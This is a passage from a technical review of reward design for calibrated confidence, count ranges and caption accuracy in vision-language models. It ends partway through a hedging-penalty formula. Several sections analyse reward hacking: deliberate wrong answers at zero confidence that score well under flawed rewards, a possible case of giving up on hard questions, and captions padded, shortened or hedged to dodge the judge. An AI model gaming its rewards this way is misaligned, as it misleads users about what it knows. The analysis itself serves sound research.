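A description needs a score for each claim, and the closest experiment comes from radiology. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma, a small medical vision-language model from Google, to attach confidence scores to its chest X-ray reports. In one version of their method, ConRad, the model writes its findings and then a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole report. In the other, it writes a score after every sentence.

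Both versions use the logarithmic score, which the sentence-level version averages over the sentences in the report. Whole reports are rarely entirely right or wrong, so they get a quality score q between 0 and 1, and the reward for a stated confidence c is

q ln c + (1 − q) ln(1 − c)

This reward is highest on average when c equals the quality the model should expect. If q is 0.3, a stated confidence of 0.3 gives a reward of −0.61, and a stated confidence of 0.9 gives −1.64. A report-level confidence of 30% therefore means that the model predicts a quality score of 0.3, not that the report has a 30% chance of being free of errors.

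The quality score, called GREEN, comes from a language model that compares the generated report with a radiologist's, looking for matching findings and clinically significant errors. For single sentences, Bani-Harouni and colleagues adapted it to check only whether the radiologist's report supports the finding. A true finding that the radiologist didn't mention would therefore count as wrong, and a finding missing from the generated report doesn't affect any sentence's score.

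The logarithmic score can reward deliberate errors, and averaging over sentences can reward leaving out uncertain ones. ConRad avoids both problems by training only the confidence scores. The words of the report aren't rewarded or penalized, so the model has no incentive to write worse findings or fewer of them. This training also doesn't teach the model which findings to include or how to phrase them.

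The table gives the report-level results on MIMIC-CXR, the collection that supplied the training images. Correlation here is between stated confidence and GREEN.

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the released model | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning on written quality scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Agreement among sampled reports | 0.436 | 0.333 |
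| Probe on the model's activations | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

ConRad did slightly better than the probe on both measures, although the confidence intervals overlap. This is encouraging because the probe uses the model's activations, whereas ConRad gives its score in the report, where the user can see it. ConRad's reports averaged 0.252 on GREEN, about the same as when the researchers asked the released model for confidence (0.257) and lower than when they asked only for a report (0.283). Asking for a score apparently lowered report quality, and the training made little further difference.

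Calibration error alone makes the confidence scores look better than they are. The reports' average quality is 0.252, so a model that wrote "3" after every report would have a calibration error of about 0.05, half of ConRad's. The correlation is better evidence that the score is useful, since a constant score would not correlate with quality.

Sentence-level scores were harder to train. Calibration error fell from 0.438 to 0.239, and AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.633. The reference reports supported only 42% of the trained model's sentences, so writing "4" every time would have had a calibration error of about 0.02. The scores did contain some information, as the share of supported sentences at each threshold shows:

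| Sentences kept | Released model: number | Released model: supported | ConRad: number | ConRad: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,131 | 42.5% | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 6 or higher | 6,081 | 42.6% | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Confidence 8 or higher | 5,128 | 44.7% | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 1,379 | 44.7% | 53 | 64.2% |

By subtraction, the references supported about 28% of the sentences that ConRad scored below 6. A radiologist with little time could check those first. But more than a third of the sentences given full confidence also lacked support, so high-scoring sentences still need checking. Deleting every sentence that scored below 10 lowered GREEN for the remaining reports from 0.262 to 0.097, because it also removed most of the correct findings.

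Three clinicians also rated every sentence in 50 of the reports. The correlation between ConRad's report-level confidence and the average rating was 0.268, compared with 0.069 for the released model. This evidence is too weak to support Bani-Harouni and colleagues' description of the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement. With 50 reports, a correlation of 0.268 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.5. Under a stricter standard, which required most raters to accept every sentence in the report, the correlation was 0.103 and the AUROC was 0.610.

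### Training with noisy images and with emotions

Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, also compare each image with a damaged copy, but they compute the model's confidence from the probabilities of the words in its response instead of asking the model to state it. For 1,936 questions, they added noise to the parts of the image that seemed most relevant, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward that has two confidence terms. One rewards the model for being more confident with the clean image than with the noisy one. The other adds the confidence to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts it if wrong.

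The second term isn't a proper scoring rule. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average, while a confidence of 1 earns 0.20. The average reward is therefore highest at a confidence of 1 when the answer is more likely right than wrong, and at 0 when it is more likely wrong.

After training, the model's confidence fell about four times as much as before when the researchers added noise to images, but its calibration on clean images barely changed. On a set of competition mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 64.6 to 62.2 points and accuracy rose from 23.0% to 26.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout and both figures cover the same problems, its average confidence rose by about a point, and calibration improved only because the model got more answers right. A model's confidence can therefore become more sensitive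 to image damage without becoming a more realistic measure of whether its answers are correct.

In *EmoCaliber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model to name the emotion a picture evokes. The task is unusual because a picture may support several answers. One viewer of a landscape may feel awe and another sadness, and the reference answer is the label most annotators chose. The model's stated confidence is therefore partly a forecast of how people will label the picture.

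Before any reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own answers, each with a confidence score. Right answers got scores between 0.5 and 1, which were higher when the model had given the answer's words more probability. Wrong answers got scores between 0 and 0.5, which were lower when the emotion was further from the reference label. If the label was "amusement", for example, "contentment" got a higher score than "anger". They then trained the model using GRPO, with a reward that adds the logarithmic score, 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for the correct format.

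The supervised stage produced most of the improvement in calibration. On pictures from familiar sources with six or more possible emotions, calibration error was 49.2 points when the researchers asked the original model for its confidence, 14.7 after the supervised stage, and 13.6 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made more difference on positive-or-negative questions, where it lowered the error from 7.3 to 4.8 points. These results suggest that researchers should report calibration just before reinforcement learning starts, because if they compare only with the released model, they will credit the reward with gains that came from written examples.

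### Whether the models exploited flaws in the rewards

Tan and colleagues compared reward functions on text-only questions, and their analysis covers most of the rewards used here. A Brier penalty prevents deliberate errors only if its weight is at most 1, but VL-Calibration gives it a weight of 2. On the first two terms of the reward, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right earns −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reasoning confidence of 0 earns 0. The wrong answer needn't lose anything on the visual term either, because a reasoning confidence of 0 makes the harmonic mean of the two confidences 0 whatever the visual confidence is.

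Xiao and colleagues' own experiments show no sign that this happened on a large scale. Accuracy rose with VL-Calibration even on the hardest benchmarks, and on average it was higher than with RLCR, which uses a safe weight. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a retest, reported in *Separating Capability from Confidence*. They trained two small models on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, with several rewards. The table shows accuracy on SLAKE's test questions, averaged over three runs.

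| Reward | Qwen3-VL-2B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.9% | 67.7% |
| RLCR | 60.8% | 65.7% |
| VL-Calibration | 59.1% | 58.7% |

Tan and colleagues' analysis would predict MedGemma's nine-point shortfall if the model gave up on some hard questions. The longer output or the visual target could also have interfered with learning the answers, so the shortfall isn't proof. Training with weights of 1 and 2, with everything else unchanged, and comparing accuracy on the hardest questions would settle whether the model gave up on them.

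EmoCaliber's reward has the flaw in a more serious form. It adds a logarithmic score to a mark of 1 for a correct answer, so a deliberate error at zero confidence earns more on average than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The model got only about 54% of the many-emotion questions right before reinforcement learning, so the flaw could have affected many pictures. Yet accuracy rose by a point, possibly because the model rarely gave a wrong answer with low enough confidence to benefit. When the honest answer has a 50% chance of being right, a deliberate error earns more only if the model states a confidence below about 0.18, and the supervised examples gave such low scores only to emotions far from the reference label.

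Tan and colleagues also ranked the safe rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence, and found that trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less. A trainer who worries more about confident miscounts than needless caution could therefore choose a safe reward that favours caution without giving the model an incentive to make deliberate errors, but none of these image experiments tried this.

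### Confidence values the model rarely writes

GRPO can't reward a confidence of 3 if every sampled answer has a confidence of 9 or 10. Confidence can still fall in steps, from 9 to 8 and then to 7, as long as the model occasionally samples the next lower value.

The released MedGemma started with a narrow range of confidence scores. In the radiology test, it gave fewer than 1% of its sentences a score below 6, although more than half of all its sentences were unsupported by the references. If each sampled score had the same small chance of being below 6, about 94% of groups of eight would contain no score that low. ConRad widened the range, with 27% of sentences scoring below 6 after training.

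But it stopped well short of what the reward favours. A model that couldn't tell which sentences were wrong would maximise the logarithmic score by writing "4" every time, yet ConRad gave 73% of its sentences a 6 or higher. Poor information about errors can't explain these high scores, since it would push them towards 4. The cause may be the model's initial tendencies or the division by the standard deviation in ordinary GRPO, which can favour overconfidence. Wu and colleagues left that division out.

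Supervised examples can widen the range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning begins, as in EmoCaliber, but the examples need intermediate values. Bani-Harouni and colleagues fine-tuned MedGemma on examples that marked each sentence only as right or wrong. This did not reduce calibration error, which was 0.446, compared with 0.438 for the released model.

### New kinds of image

A user's photographs will often differ from the training images, and some of the results on unfamiliar images are good. ConRad was trained only on MIMIC-CXR, but its calibration error on chest X-rays from another collection, IU X-ray, was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the released model. Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't report how well the scores ranked those reports. EmoCaliber was trained on other kinds of photographs, but it had an AUROC of 0.72 on a mix of abstract pictures, art photographs and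 images chosen to separate emotions from their usual objects. That is about the same as on familiar sources and better than its base model's 0.61.

VL-Calibration's results depend on the benchmark. On the photographs of A-OKVQA, the paper reports a calibration error of 0.022 for the released 4B model, 0.112 after training with RLCR, and 0.017 after training with VL-Calibration. The reported fall from 0.112 to 0.017 is therefore mostly due to RLCR having made calibration worse. VL-Calibration did improve the ranking of answers, raising AUROC from 0.584 to 0.695. On MMMU-Pro, calibration error after VL-Calibration was still 0.335 for the 4B model and 0.220 for the 8B model.

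The retest by Xie and colleagues is less favourable. They tested their models on six medical question sets that they hadn't used in training, and compared stated confidence with their own method, DualRead. DualRead trains the model only to answer correctly and then leaves it unchanged. Probes read its activations just before it responds and again after it has answered, partly to check whether the image supports the answer, and the program averages the two resulting estimates. These are the AUROCs:

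| Model and source of confidence | SLAKE | Six unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B as released, stated | 0.579 | 0.696 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B with RLCR, stated | 0.822 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B with VL-Calibration, stated | 0.756 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, DualRead | 0.952 | 0.666 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B as released, stated | 0.615 | 0.590 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B with RLCR, stated | 0.771 | 0.601 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B with VL-Calibration, stated | 0.851 | 0.661 |
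| MedGemma 1.5 4B, DualRead | 0.947 | 0.647 |

Most of the gain disappeared on the unseen sets. For the Qwen model, stated confidence ranked answers less well after either kind of calibration training than before it. This comparison is imperfect because the trained models also gave different answers. DualRead was far ahead on SLAKE but lost most of its lead on the unseen sets, so reading the activations directly doesn't solve the transfer problem. SLAKE is a narrow training set, and a broader one might have transferred better.

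Xie and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on the image. They kept the question and replaced the image with a real one that called for a different answer. Among cases where the model went from right to wrong, they measured how often its confidence fell, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence was as likely to rise as to fall. On SLAKE, VL-Calibration scored 0.553 with the Qwen model and 0.608 with MedGemma. When the model gave the same answer to both images, the scores were 0.500 and 0.580. DualRead scored 0.784 and 0.819 overall.

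In this setting, training a separate visual score did little to make the stated confidence follow the image. This may be partly because the trained models gave mostly very high or very low scores, so the confidence often couldn't reflect a modest loss of visual support. The retest covers only short medical answers from small models, and it comes from a paper promoting a competing method.

Sampling several answers needs no calibration training, so it has no learned confidence scale that could fail to transfer to new datasets. On VQA-RAD, one of the six unseen sets, agreement among eight answers from the Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.728 for DualRead. With MedGemma, DualRead scored slightly higher, at 0.756 compared with 0.739 for sampling. The drawback of sampling is that the model must generate eight answers to every question.

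## Training experiments: rewards for counts and ranges

If a model states 40% confidence in a count of 31 birds, the user can tell that the count is probably wrong, but not whether the true number is nearer 33 or 60. A range shows both that the count is uncertain and how far off it might be. How much ranges could help depends on how often current models miscount and by how much.

### How well models count now

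*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on photographs from FSC-147, a dataset in which annotators marked each object of one kind with a dot. The models had to answer with a single number. The table shows how often six of them got the exact count.

| Model | 8–15 objects | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 75% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
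| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 70% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 40% | 45% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Each figure is based on only 20 or 40 photographs, and the only OpenAI model is a small one, so the strongest models may do better than the table shows. On another set of photographs, with two to ten objects, the nine models gave the exact count 59% to 92% of the time.

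Many of the wrong counts were close. With 16 to 25 objects, the average error was 0.3 objects for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 for GPT-5 mini, the least accurate of the nine models by this measure. With 61 to 80 objects, average errors ranged from 5.5 to almost 24. The number of objects alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number of plain black dots at least 80% of the time up to about 150 dots, far beyond its limit on photographs.

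Jia and colleagues also let the models place numbered tags on the objects and look at the tagged picture before answering. On the FSC-147 photographs, this did not reliably improve accuracy for any model. The models that could place tags accurately erred mostly by skipping objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, left 29% of objects untagged.

Near misses are also common in video. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on ten frames from each of 2,600 computer-made clips containing 5 to 50 identical cubes or spheres. No model gave the exact count on more than 27.6% of the clips, whereas people who saw the same frames were exactly right on 90.8% of a sample of the clips. GPT-5.4 was exactly right on 25.7% of the clips but within 10% of the true count on 70.5%. If its stated confidence in each exact count were calibrated, that confidence would average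 about 26%, and a user might discard counts that were good enough.

Several models repeatedly gave the same few numbers. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 10, 12, 20, 30 or 50 for about 80% of the clips and never answered 40, so it was right on 95% of the clips with 20 objects and on none with 40. Some models declined to answer more often as the clips became more crowded, but the answers they did give were still unreliable. InternVL2.5-78B answered for only 18 of the 100 clips with 50 objects and got one right.

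Mixing different kinds of object in a picture can make counting harder. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave eight older models drawings of triangles, circles or squares, alone or mixed, with up to 20 of each shape. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, got 60% of the counts right when a drawing had one kind of shape and 45% when it had three. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 30%. But the drawings with three kinds also had about three times as many shapes, so crowding may account for part of the drop. Jia and colleagues tested models on 16 pictures of mixed shapes, asking for the total number of shapes in each. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 87.5% of the pictures, and two other models on 37.5%.

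Busy backgrounds and patterned objects also cause errors. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues changed one feature of a picture at a time and measured the average error as a share of the true count. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, this error was 9% to 11% on plain coloured backgrounds and 56% on a dotted one, perhaps because the model counted some of the dots. Kimi-VL's error on the dotted background was only 12%. Cross-hatched objects raised the error to between 36% and 80% in all four models tested.

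The error also depended on how the question was worded. When Sengupta and colleagues named the colour of the objects instead of asking for "distinct objects", the error of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on textured backgrounds fell from 64% to 21%. Because errors vary this much, no fixed margin such as "give or take 10%" would suit every picture, so a model would have to learn how wide a range to give for each one.

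### Exact answers and partial credit

The simplest reward for counting gives credit only for the exact number. In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2-VL on counting questions that involve arithmetic about computer-drawn scenes. They first fine-tuned the model on written reasoning, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a count that matched the reference and 0 for any other. For a picture with 23 objects, answers of 22 and 60 would both receive 0.

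If a picture shows 23 objects and a model answers 20, 30 or 50 on every run, a reward for exact matches gives every answer 0, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A reward based on distance would rank 20 above 30 and 30 above 50, so training could move the answers towards 23.

*Reason-RFT* includes a graded reward for numerical answers other than counts. It gives full reward to answers within 5% of the truth, none to those more than 20% off, and a smoothly decreasing amount in between. For the 23 objects, it would give 1 to an answer of 22, 0.44 to 20 and 0 to 60.

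Partial credit trains a model to count better, but it gives the model no reason to express uncertainty, because "22" and "about 22" contain the same number and earn the same reward. A reward for ranges can distinguish a model whose range accounts for a possible error of four from one whose range doesn't. The simplest version gives 1 if the range contains the true count and 0 if not. Under this rule, a correct "0 to 100" earns as much as a correct "22 to 24" and is much more likely to be correct, so a model trained this way would learn to write the widest range it could.

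### REC-RL, step by step

Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *REC-RL*, combine partial credit with a range. Their task is to count the objects that fit a description, such as green pears on a table, and not every object of a kind. For each picture the model samples eight replies, and the training program scores each as follows:

1. The reply must contain some reasoning, then a range, then a single count, each inside its own tags. Following this format earns 1.
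2. The program measures how close any number y is to the true count N with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve: closeness = exp(−20 × ((y − N) ÷ N)²). If y is off by half of N or more, its closeness is 0.
3. The answer term is the closeness of the single count.
4. The range term is 0 if the range misses the true count. If the range contains it, the term is the average closeness of the two ends.
5. The total is the format mark, plus the answer term, plus the range term times a weight. The best weight the researchers tried was 0.2.

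For a picture with 23 objects, these rules give the following rewards:

| Range and answer | Exact match | REC-RL answer term | REC-RL range term | REC-RL total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 to 24, answer 23 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.19 |
| 18 to 26, answer 22 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 2.07 |
| 20 to 21, answer 20 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 to 100, answer 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The range from 0 to 100 contains the true value but gets no reward, because both ends are too far from it. REC-RL therefore avoids rewarding very wide ranges, which would be rewarded if a range only had to contain the true value.

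Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 examples. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on the full training set of 10,555 examples and with FGRPR, an earlier method that also uses GRPO with a graded reward. The table gives the average error, in objects, on the test pictures.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.67 | 9.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.90 | 9.05 |
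| FGRPR | 5.86 | 5.67 |
| REC-RL | 5.48 | 5.06 |

FGRPR already used reinforcement learning with graded rewards, which accounts for most of the improvement. REC-RL improved on FGRPR most clearly by avoiding very large misses. For the 7B model, the root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily, fell from 23.2 with FGRPR to 13.9 with REC-RL.

The 7B model also did better than FGRPR on ordinary counting of sheep, printed characters, pedestrians, wheat heads and cars. On manatees, the one category outside the training domains, its average error was 6.45, compared with 8.16 for FGRPR and 5.82 for the untrained GPT-4o.

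To see what the range term contributed, the researchers varied its weight on the 3B model.

| Weight on the range term | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.62 | 17.06 |
| 0.2 | 5.48 | 16.51 |
| 0.4 | 5.54 | 16.66 |
| 1 | 5.68 | 24.39 |

At the best weight, adding the range lowered the average error by 0.14 objects. The researchers describe this gain as a significant leap, but the paper gives one result per weight, so a difference this small could be due to chance. At a weight of 1, large misses got worse, which the researchers attribute to the model fitting its ranges at the expense of its final count.

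### Whether the range expresses doubt

Liu and colleagues treat the range as a rough estimate that guides the model towards its answer, and they judge it by that answer's error. They don't report how often the ranges contain the true count. The ranges in the paper's three examples all do (15 to 20 for 19 people, 10 to 20 for 14 glass balls, and 20 to 25 for 24 cars), but the examples are hand-picked. Every bound is a multiple of five, so the model may have been rounding rather than estimating its own error.

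The reward gives the model some reason to widen its range when it is uncertain. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 80% to there being 23 objects and 20% to there being 24. A range of 23 to 23 earns a range term of 0.80 on average, while 23 to 24 earns 0.98.

Now suppose the other possibility is 30, because the model may have overlooked a cluster of seven. Its probability is still one in five, but the range 23 to 30 earns only 0.60 on average, compared with 0.80 for 23 to 23, so the best range now leaves out 30. A model perfectly trained on this reward would include possible small errors in its ranges but leave out equally likely large ones. Users also couldn't read its ranges as 95% or 50% ranges, because the chance that a range contains the true count would vary from picture to picture.

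The incentive is also weak. At a weight of 0.2, the range from 10 to 20 for the 14 glass balls adds about 0.02 to the reward, while the answer of 15 adds 0.90. The reward scores the range and the answer separately, so a reply of "22 to 24, answer 30" breaks no rule and still earns the reward for its range. REC-RL's range is best understood as a step towards the count, though it may also provide some information about the model's doubt.

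### A score for honest ranges

The interval score ties a range to a stated level of confidence. For a range from l to u at level 1 − a, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2 ÷ a) × (distance by which the true count falls outside the range)

Lower is better. For a 95% range, a is 0.05, so each object by which the range misses costs 40. With 23 objects in the picture, three ranges compare as follows:

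| 95% range | Reward for containing the truth | REC-RL range term | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 26 | 1 | 0.55 | 8 |
| 20 to 21 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| 0 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

The range from 18 to 26 contains the true count, so its score is just its width, 8. The range from 20 to 21 has a width of 1 but misses by 2, which adds a penalty of 80, for a score of 81. The range from 0 to 100 also contains the true count, but its width of 100 gives it the worst score of the three.

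With a penalty of 40 for each object by which the range misses the true count, the model scores best by giving its true 95% range. Raising the upper bound by one object always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the true count lies above the old bound. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such a miss is more than 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds for the lower bound, so the best range leaves out at most 2.5% of the probability on each side. In the example of the overlooked cluster, the model should therefore write 23 to 30. For a user who wants a rougher idea, a trainer could choose a 50% range by setting the penalty to 4 per object.

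Unlike some confidence rewards, the interval score also doesn't encourage deliberate errors, because the model can't choose the true number of birds. A model that learns to count better can write narrower ranges and score better, even without a separate reward for accuracy.

GRPO would still need a change, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can favour overconfident replies, here ones with ranges that are too narrow, as it can with stated confidence. REC-RL uses this division.

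Without the division, a crowd of 500 would influence training far more than a plate of five biscuits, because its misses are larger. Scoring the logarithms of the bounds and the true count (after adding one to each, to allow for zero) would measure errors in proportion to the count. The honest range would stay the same, because the true count would still have a 2.5% chance of falling beyond each bound.

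The reference counts also affect what the model learns. Annotators who mark only visible birds would record 31 for the flock behind the oak, and the interval score would train the model to leave out the hidden ones. Using the photographer's count of 38 instead would train the model to allow for them.

No work cited here trains a vision-language model to give count ranges that contain the true count at a stated rate, or specifically penalizes confident wrong counts. VL-Calibration comes closest. It trained confidence on general visual questions and improved the ranking of answers on a counting benchmark. The 95% ranges from older released models usually contained the true count less than a quarter of the time.

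An experiment could train one copy of a model with REC-RL's reward and another with the interval score, then compare the width of their ranges and how often those ranges contain the true count on new photographs. It should include a third copy without this training, whose ranges a program widens by a factor fitted on labelled pictures. If a trained copy can't match the third copy's coverage with narrower ranges on average, it hasn't learned which pictures it is likely to miscount.

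## Training experiments: penalising false claims in captions and the hedging this provokes

A program can score a count by subtracting it from the one right answer, but a caption makes many visual claims at once, so several groups have a judge check each claim separately. A model can avoid the penalty for false claims by reading the image more accurately, but also by saying less or hedging.

### Checking a caption claim by claim

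A model might describe the photograph of the flock as follows: "Twenty-five birds cross the open sky near a church and a leafy tree, and a man on the path carries an umbrella." A judge could split this into five claims, about the number of birds, the church, the tree, the man and the umbrella. The number and the umbrella are wrong, so the caption's precision, the share of its claims that are true, is 60%. Coverage is the share of the important facts that the caption conveys, so if a good description needs ten facts and this one conveys three, its coverage is 30%. Trainers combine the two measures because a model rewarded only for precision is encouraged to say little, while rewarding only coverage encourages padding.

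Nobody has a complete list of the important facts in an image, so each method needs a substitute. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has several vision-language models write about ten questions on each image, and a judge tries to answer them from the caption alone. The share it answers correctly is the coverage term. For the precision term, the judge splits the caption into claims and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well the image supports it. The reward is a weighted average of the two terms. Tang and colleagues argue that questions aren't enough on their own, because captions became less correct late in training while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to invented details that none of the questions covered.

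*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage against a reference caption by GPT-5-mini. To count towards precision, a claim must be true and "pointable", meaning a person could point to its subject in the image. A third score rewards clear, fluent and coherent language, but it is set to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the full reward and then with one part removed at a time. DCScore measures how correct and complete the captions are.

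| Training | DCScore | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 203 |
| Without precision | 41.2 | 163 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | 152 |
| Without the pointability rule | 39.2 | 240 |
| Without length limits | 39.0 | 81 |
| Without the language mark | 53.4 | 375 |
| Marks added before standardising | 38.0 | 96 |

Without the pointability rule, the model padded its captions with commentary, such as praise for the harmony and tranquillity of a picture of three stone blocks, which gave the judge little to refute. The last row concerns GRPO. If the program adds the marks before standardising them, a caption with high precision and low coverage can get the same advantage as one with low precision and high coverage. Standardising each mark separately distinguishes the two captions. In this experiment, training improved the model when the marks were standardised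 separately and damaged it when they were added first.

Without length limits, captions shrank by more than a third. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model was avoiding errors by saying less. But the limits work only by cancelling the language mark when a caption breaks them, so removing that mark in another run also removed the limits, and captions in that run almost tripled in length. Both runs rewarded precision, so some of the pressure to be brief must have come from the language mark, perhaps because a short caption is easier to keep clear and fluent.

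A reference caption can also show the judge where to look for errors. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that counts a claim as false when it contradicts the reference on the same point and the image confirms that it is wrong. The paper models the reference as a random sample of the facts in the image. If the reference mentions 20 of 100 facts, a single false claim has a one-in-five chance of being detected, and five false claims all go undetected 32% of the time. An invented umbrella would not be penalised if the reference didn't mention what the man was carrying.

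Captions from the trained model averaged 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for four larger models. Most of the extra length did not come from false claims. Human annotators confirmed 494 false claims in its 500 captions, and between 442 and 996 in 500 captions from each of the other models. But the annotators were labelling errors and omissions, and a caption can have few of both while being far too long for most readers.

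### How ClaimDiff-RL scores a caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* also uses a reference caption to find likely errors, and it grades how serious they are. The researchers started with Qwen3-VL-32B and fine-tuned it on captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for two million images. They then used GRPO on 10,000 of those images. The model writes eight captions for each image, and Gemini 3 Pro, now acting as the judge, compares each one with its own earlier caption:

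1. The judge lists concrete differences between the two captions, such as different counts or a detail that only one of them mentions.
2. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether the image supports the model's caption, the reference, both or neither.
3. It names any error on either side and grades its severity. A false claim gets 3, a missing or incomplete detail gets 2, and a fault of style gets 1.
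4. The program converts these grades to weights of 1.6, 1.25 and 1, and adds up the weights for each caption.

Let A be the total for the model's caption, B the total for the reference, and D the number of differences. The researchers tried two rewards:

relative reward = ½ − ½ × (A − B) ÷ (1.6 × D)

actor-only reward = 1 − A ÷ (1.6 × D)

Here the "actor" is the model in training. The judge might list four differences for the photograph of the flock:

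| Subject | Model's caption | Reference caption | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in open sky | 25 | 31 | Model, 1.6 |
| Distant building | a church | a barn | Reference, 1.6 |
| Man on the path | carries an umbrella | carries nothing | Model, 1.6 |
| Birds hidden by the tree | not mentioned | mentioned | Model, 1.25 |

A is 4.45 and B is 1.6, so the relative reward is 0.28 and the actor-only reward is 0.30. If the reference had correctly called the building a church, but in wording that still counted as a difference, the relative reward would be only 0.15 and the actor-only reward would still be 0.30. The relative reward also rewards true details that the reference lacks, because the judge can count each of them as an omission by the reference. This encourages fuller captions.

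If the judge finds no differences between the caption and the reference, both rewards take a fixed neutral value. Without this rule, a caption too vague to disagree with the reference could earn full marks.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer omissions

The weights also determine how sure a model should be before it states a detail. If the reference gives the number of birds, the penalty is 1.6 for a wrong number and 1.25 for leaving the number out. A number with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1.6 × (1 − p), which is less than 1.25 whenever p is above 22%. If all errors had equal weight, the model should state a number whenever it had any chance of being right. The researchers don't calculate these thresholds, but they trained models with three sets of weights and compared the results on 160 images with captions written by people, counting hallucinations (here, claims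 that the image contradicts) and omissions.

| Weights for style, omission and false claim | Implied threshold for stating a detail | Hallucinations per image | Omissions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0% | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 22% | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for false claims rose relative to the penalty for omissions, the model made fewer false claims and left out more. The thresholds predict the direction of this change but not its size, since hallucinations fell by 0.28 per image between the last two settings even though their thresholds are almost the same. Each setting has only one result, so some of that drop could be chance.

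Even under the strictest of these settings, a model that gives its count a 30% chance of being right does better to state it than to omit it, without having to say that the count is probably wrong. Such a reward can therefore reduce the number of false claims while still favouring claims that sound far more certain than they should.

The researchers also trained two models with a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole caption. They told the judge to consider both correctness and coverage, and to penalise hallucinations more than omissions. Both models quickly achieved high rewards while their captions became much shorter. The captions contained fewer false claims but also omitted more, especially when the judge had no reference caption to compare with.

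Counts suffered most. On a separate captioning benchmark, the researchers measured F1, which combines correctness with coverage, for nine kinds of detail. These are the scores for the number of objects:

| Training | F1 for object number |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1 |
| Whole-caption score, no reference | 31.1 |
| Whole-caption score, with reference | 37.0 |
| Actor-only reward | 45.6 |
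| Relative reward | 49.8 |

Training with either whole-caption score reduced performance on object number more than on any of the other eight kinds of detail. Counts are easy to get wrong and easy to leave out, so penalising errors favours vague phrases such as "a flock of birds". The relative reward instead raised the model's object-number score to slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 48.5.

F1 alone can't show whether the model counted better or just gave more counts. The researchers kept the vision encoder fixed during training, so any better counting must have come from better use of the encoder's output. That is plausible, since probes can often recover the true count from the activations of models that state a wrong one.

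### Hedging as a way to avoid errors

A model that wants to keep a detail without risking a false claim can hedge it. If "a barn" might be wrong, "a barn or a church" is harder to fault. The judge has instructions to treat such wording as an error where the image is clear, but *ClaimDiff-RL* adds a second deterrent. A program counts the hedges in each caption and reduces the reward R accordingly:

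R × exp(−c × max(0, hedges − free quota)), with c = 0.1

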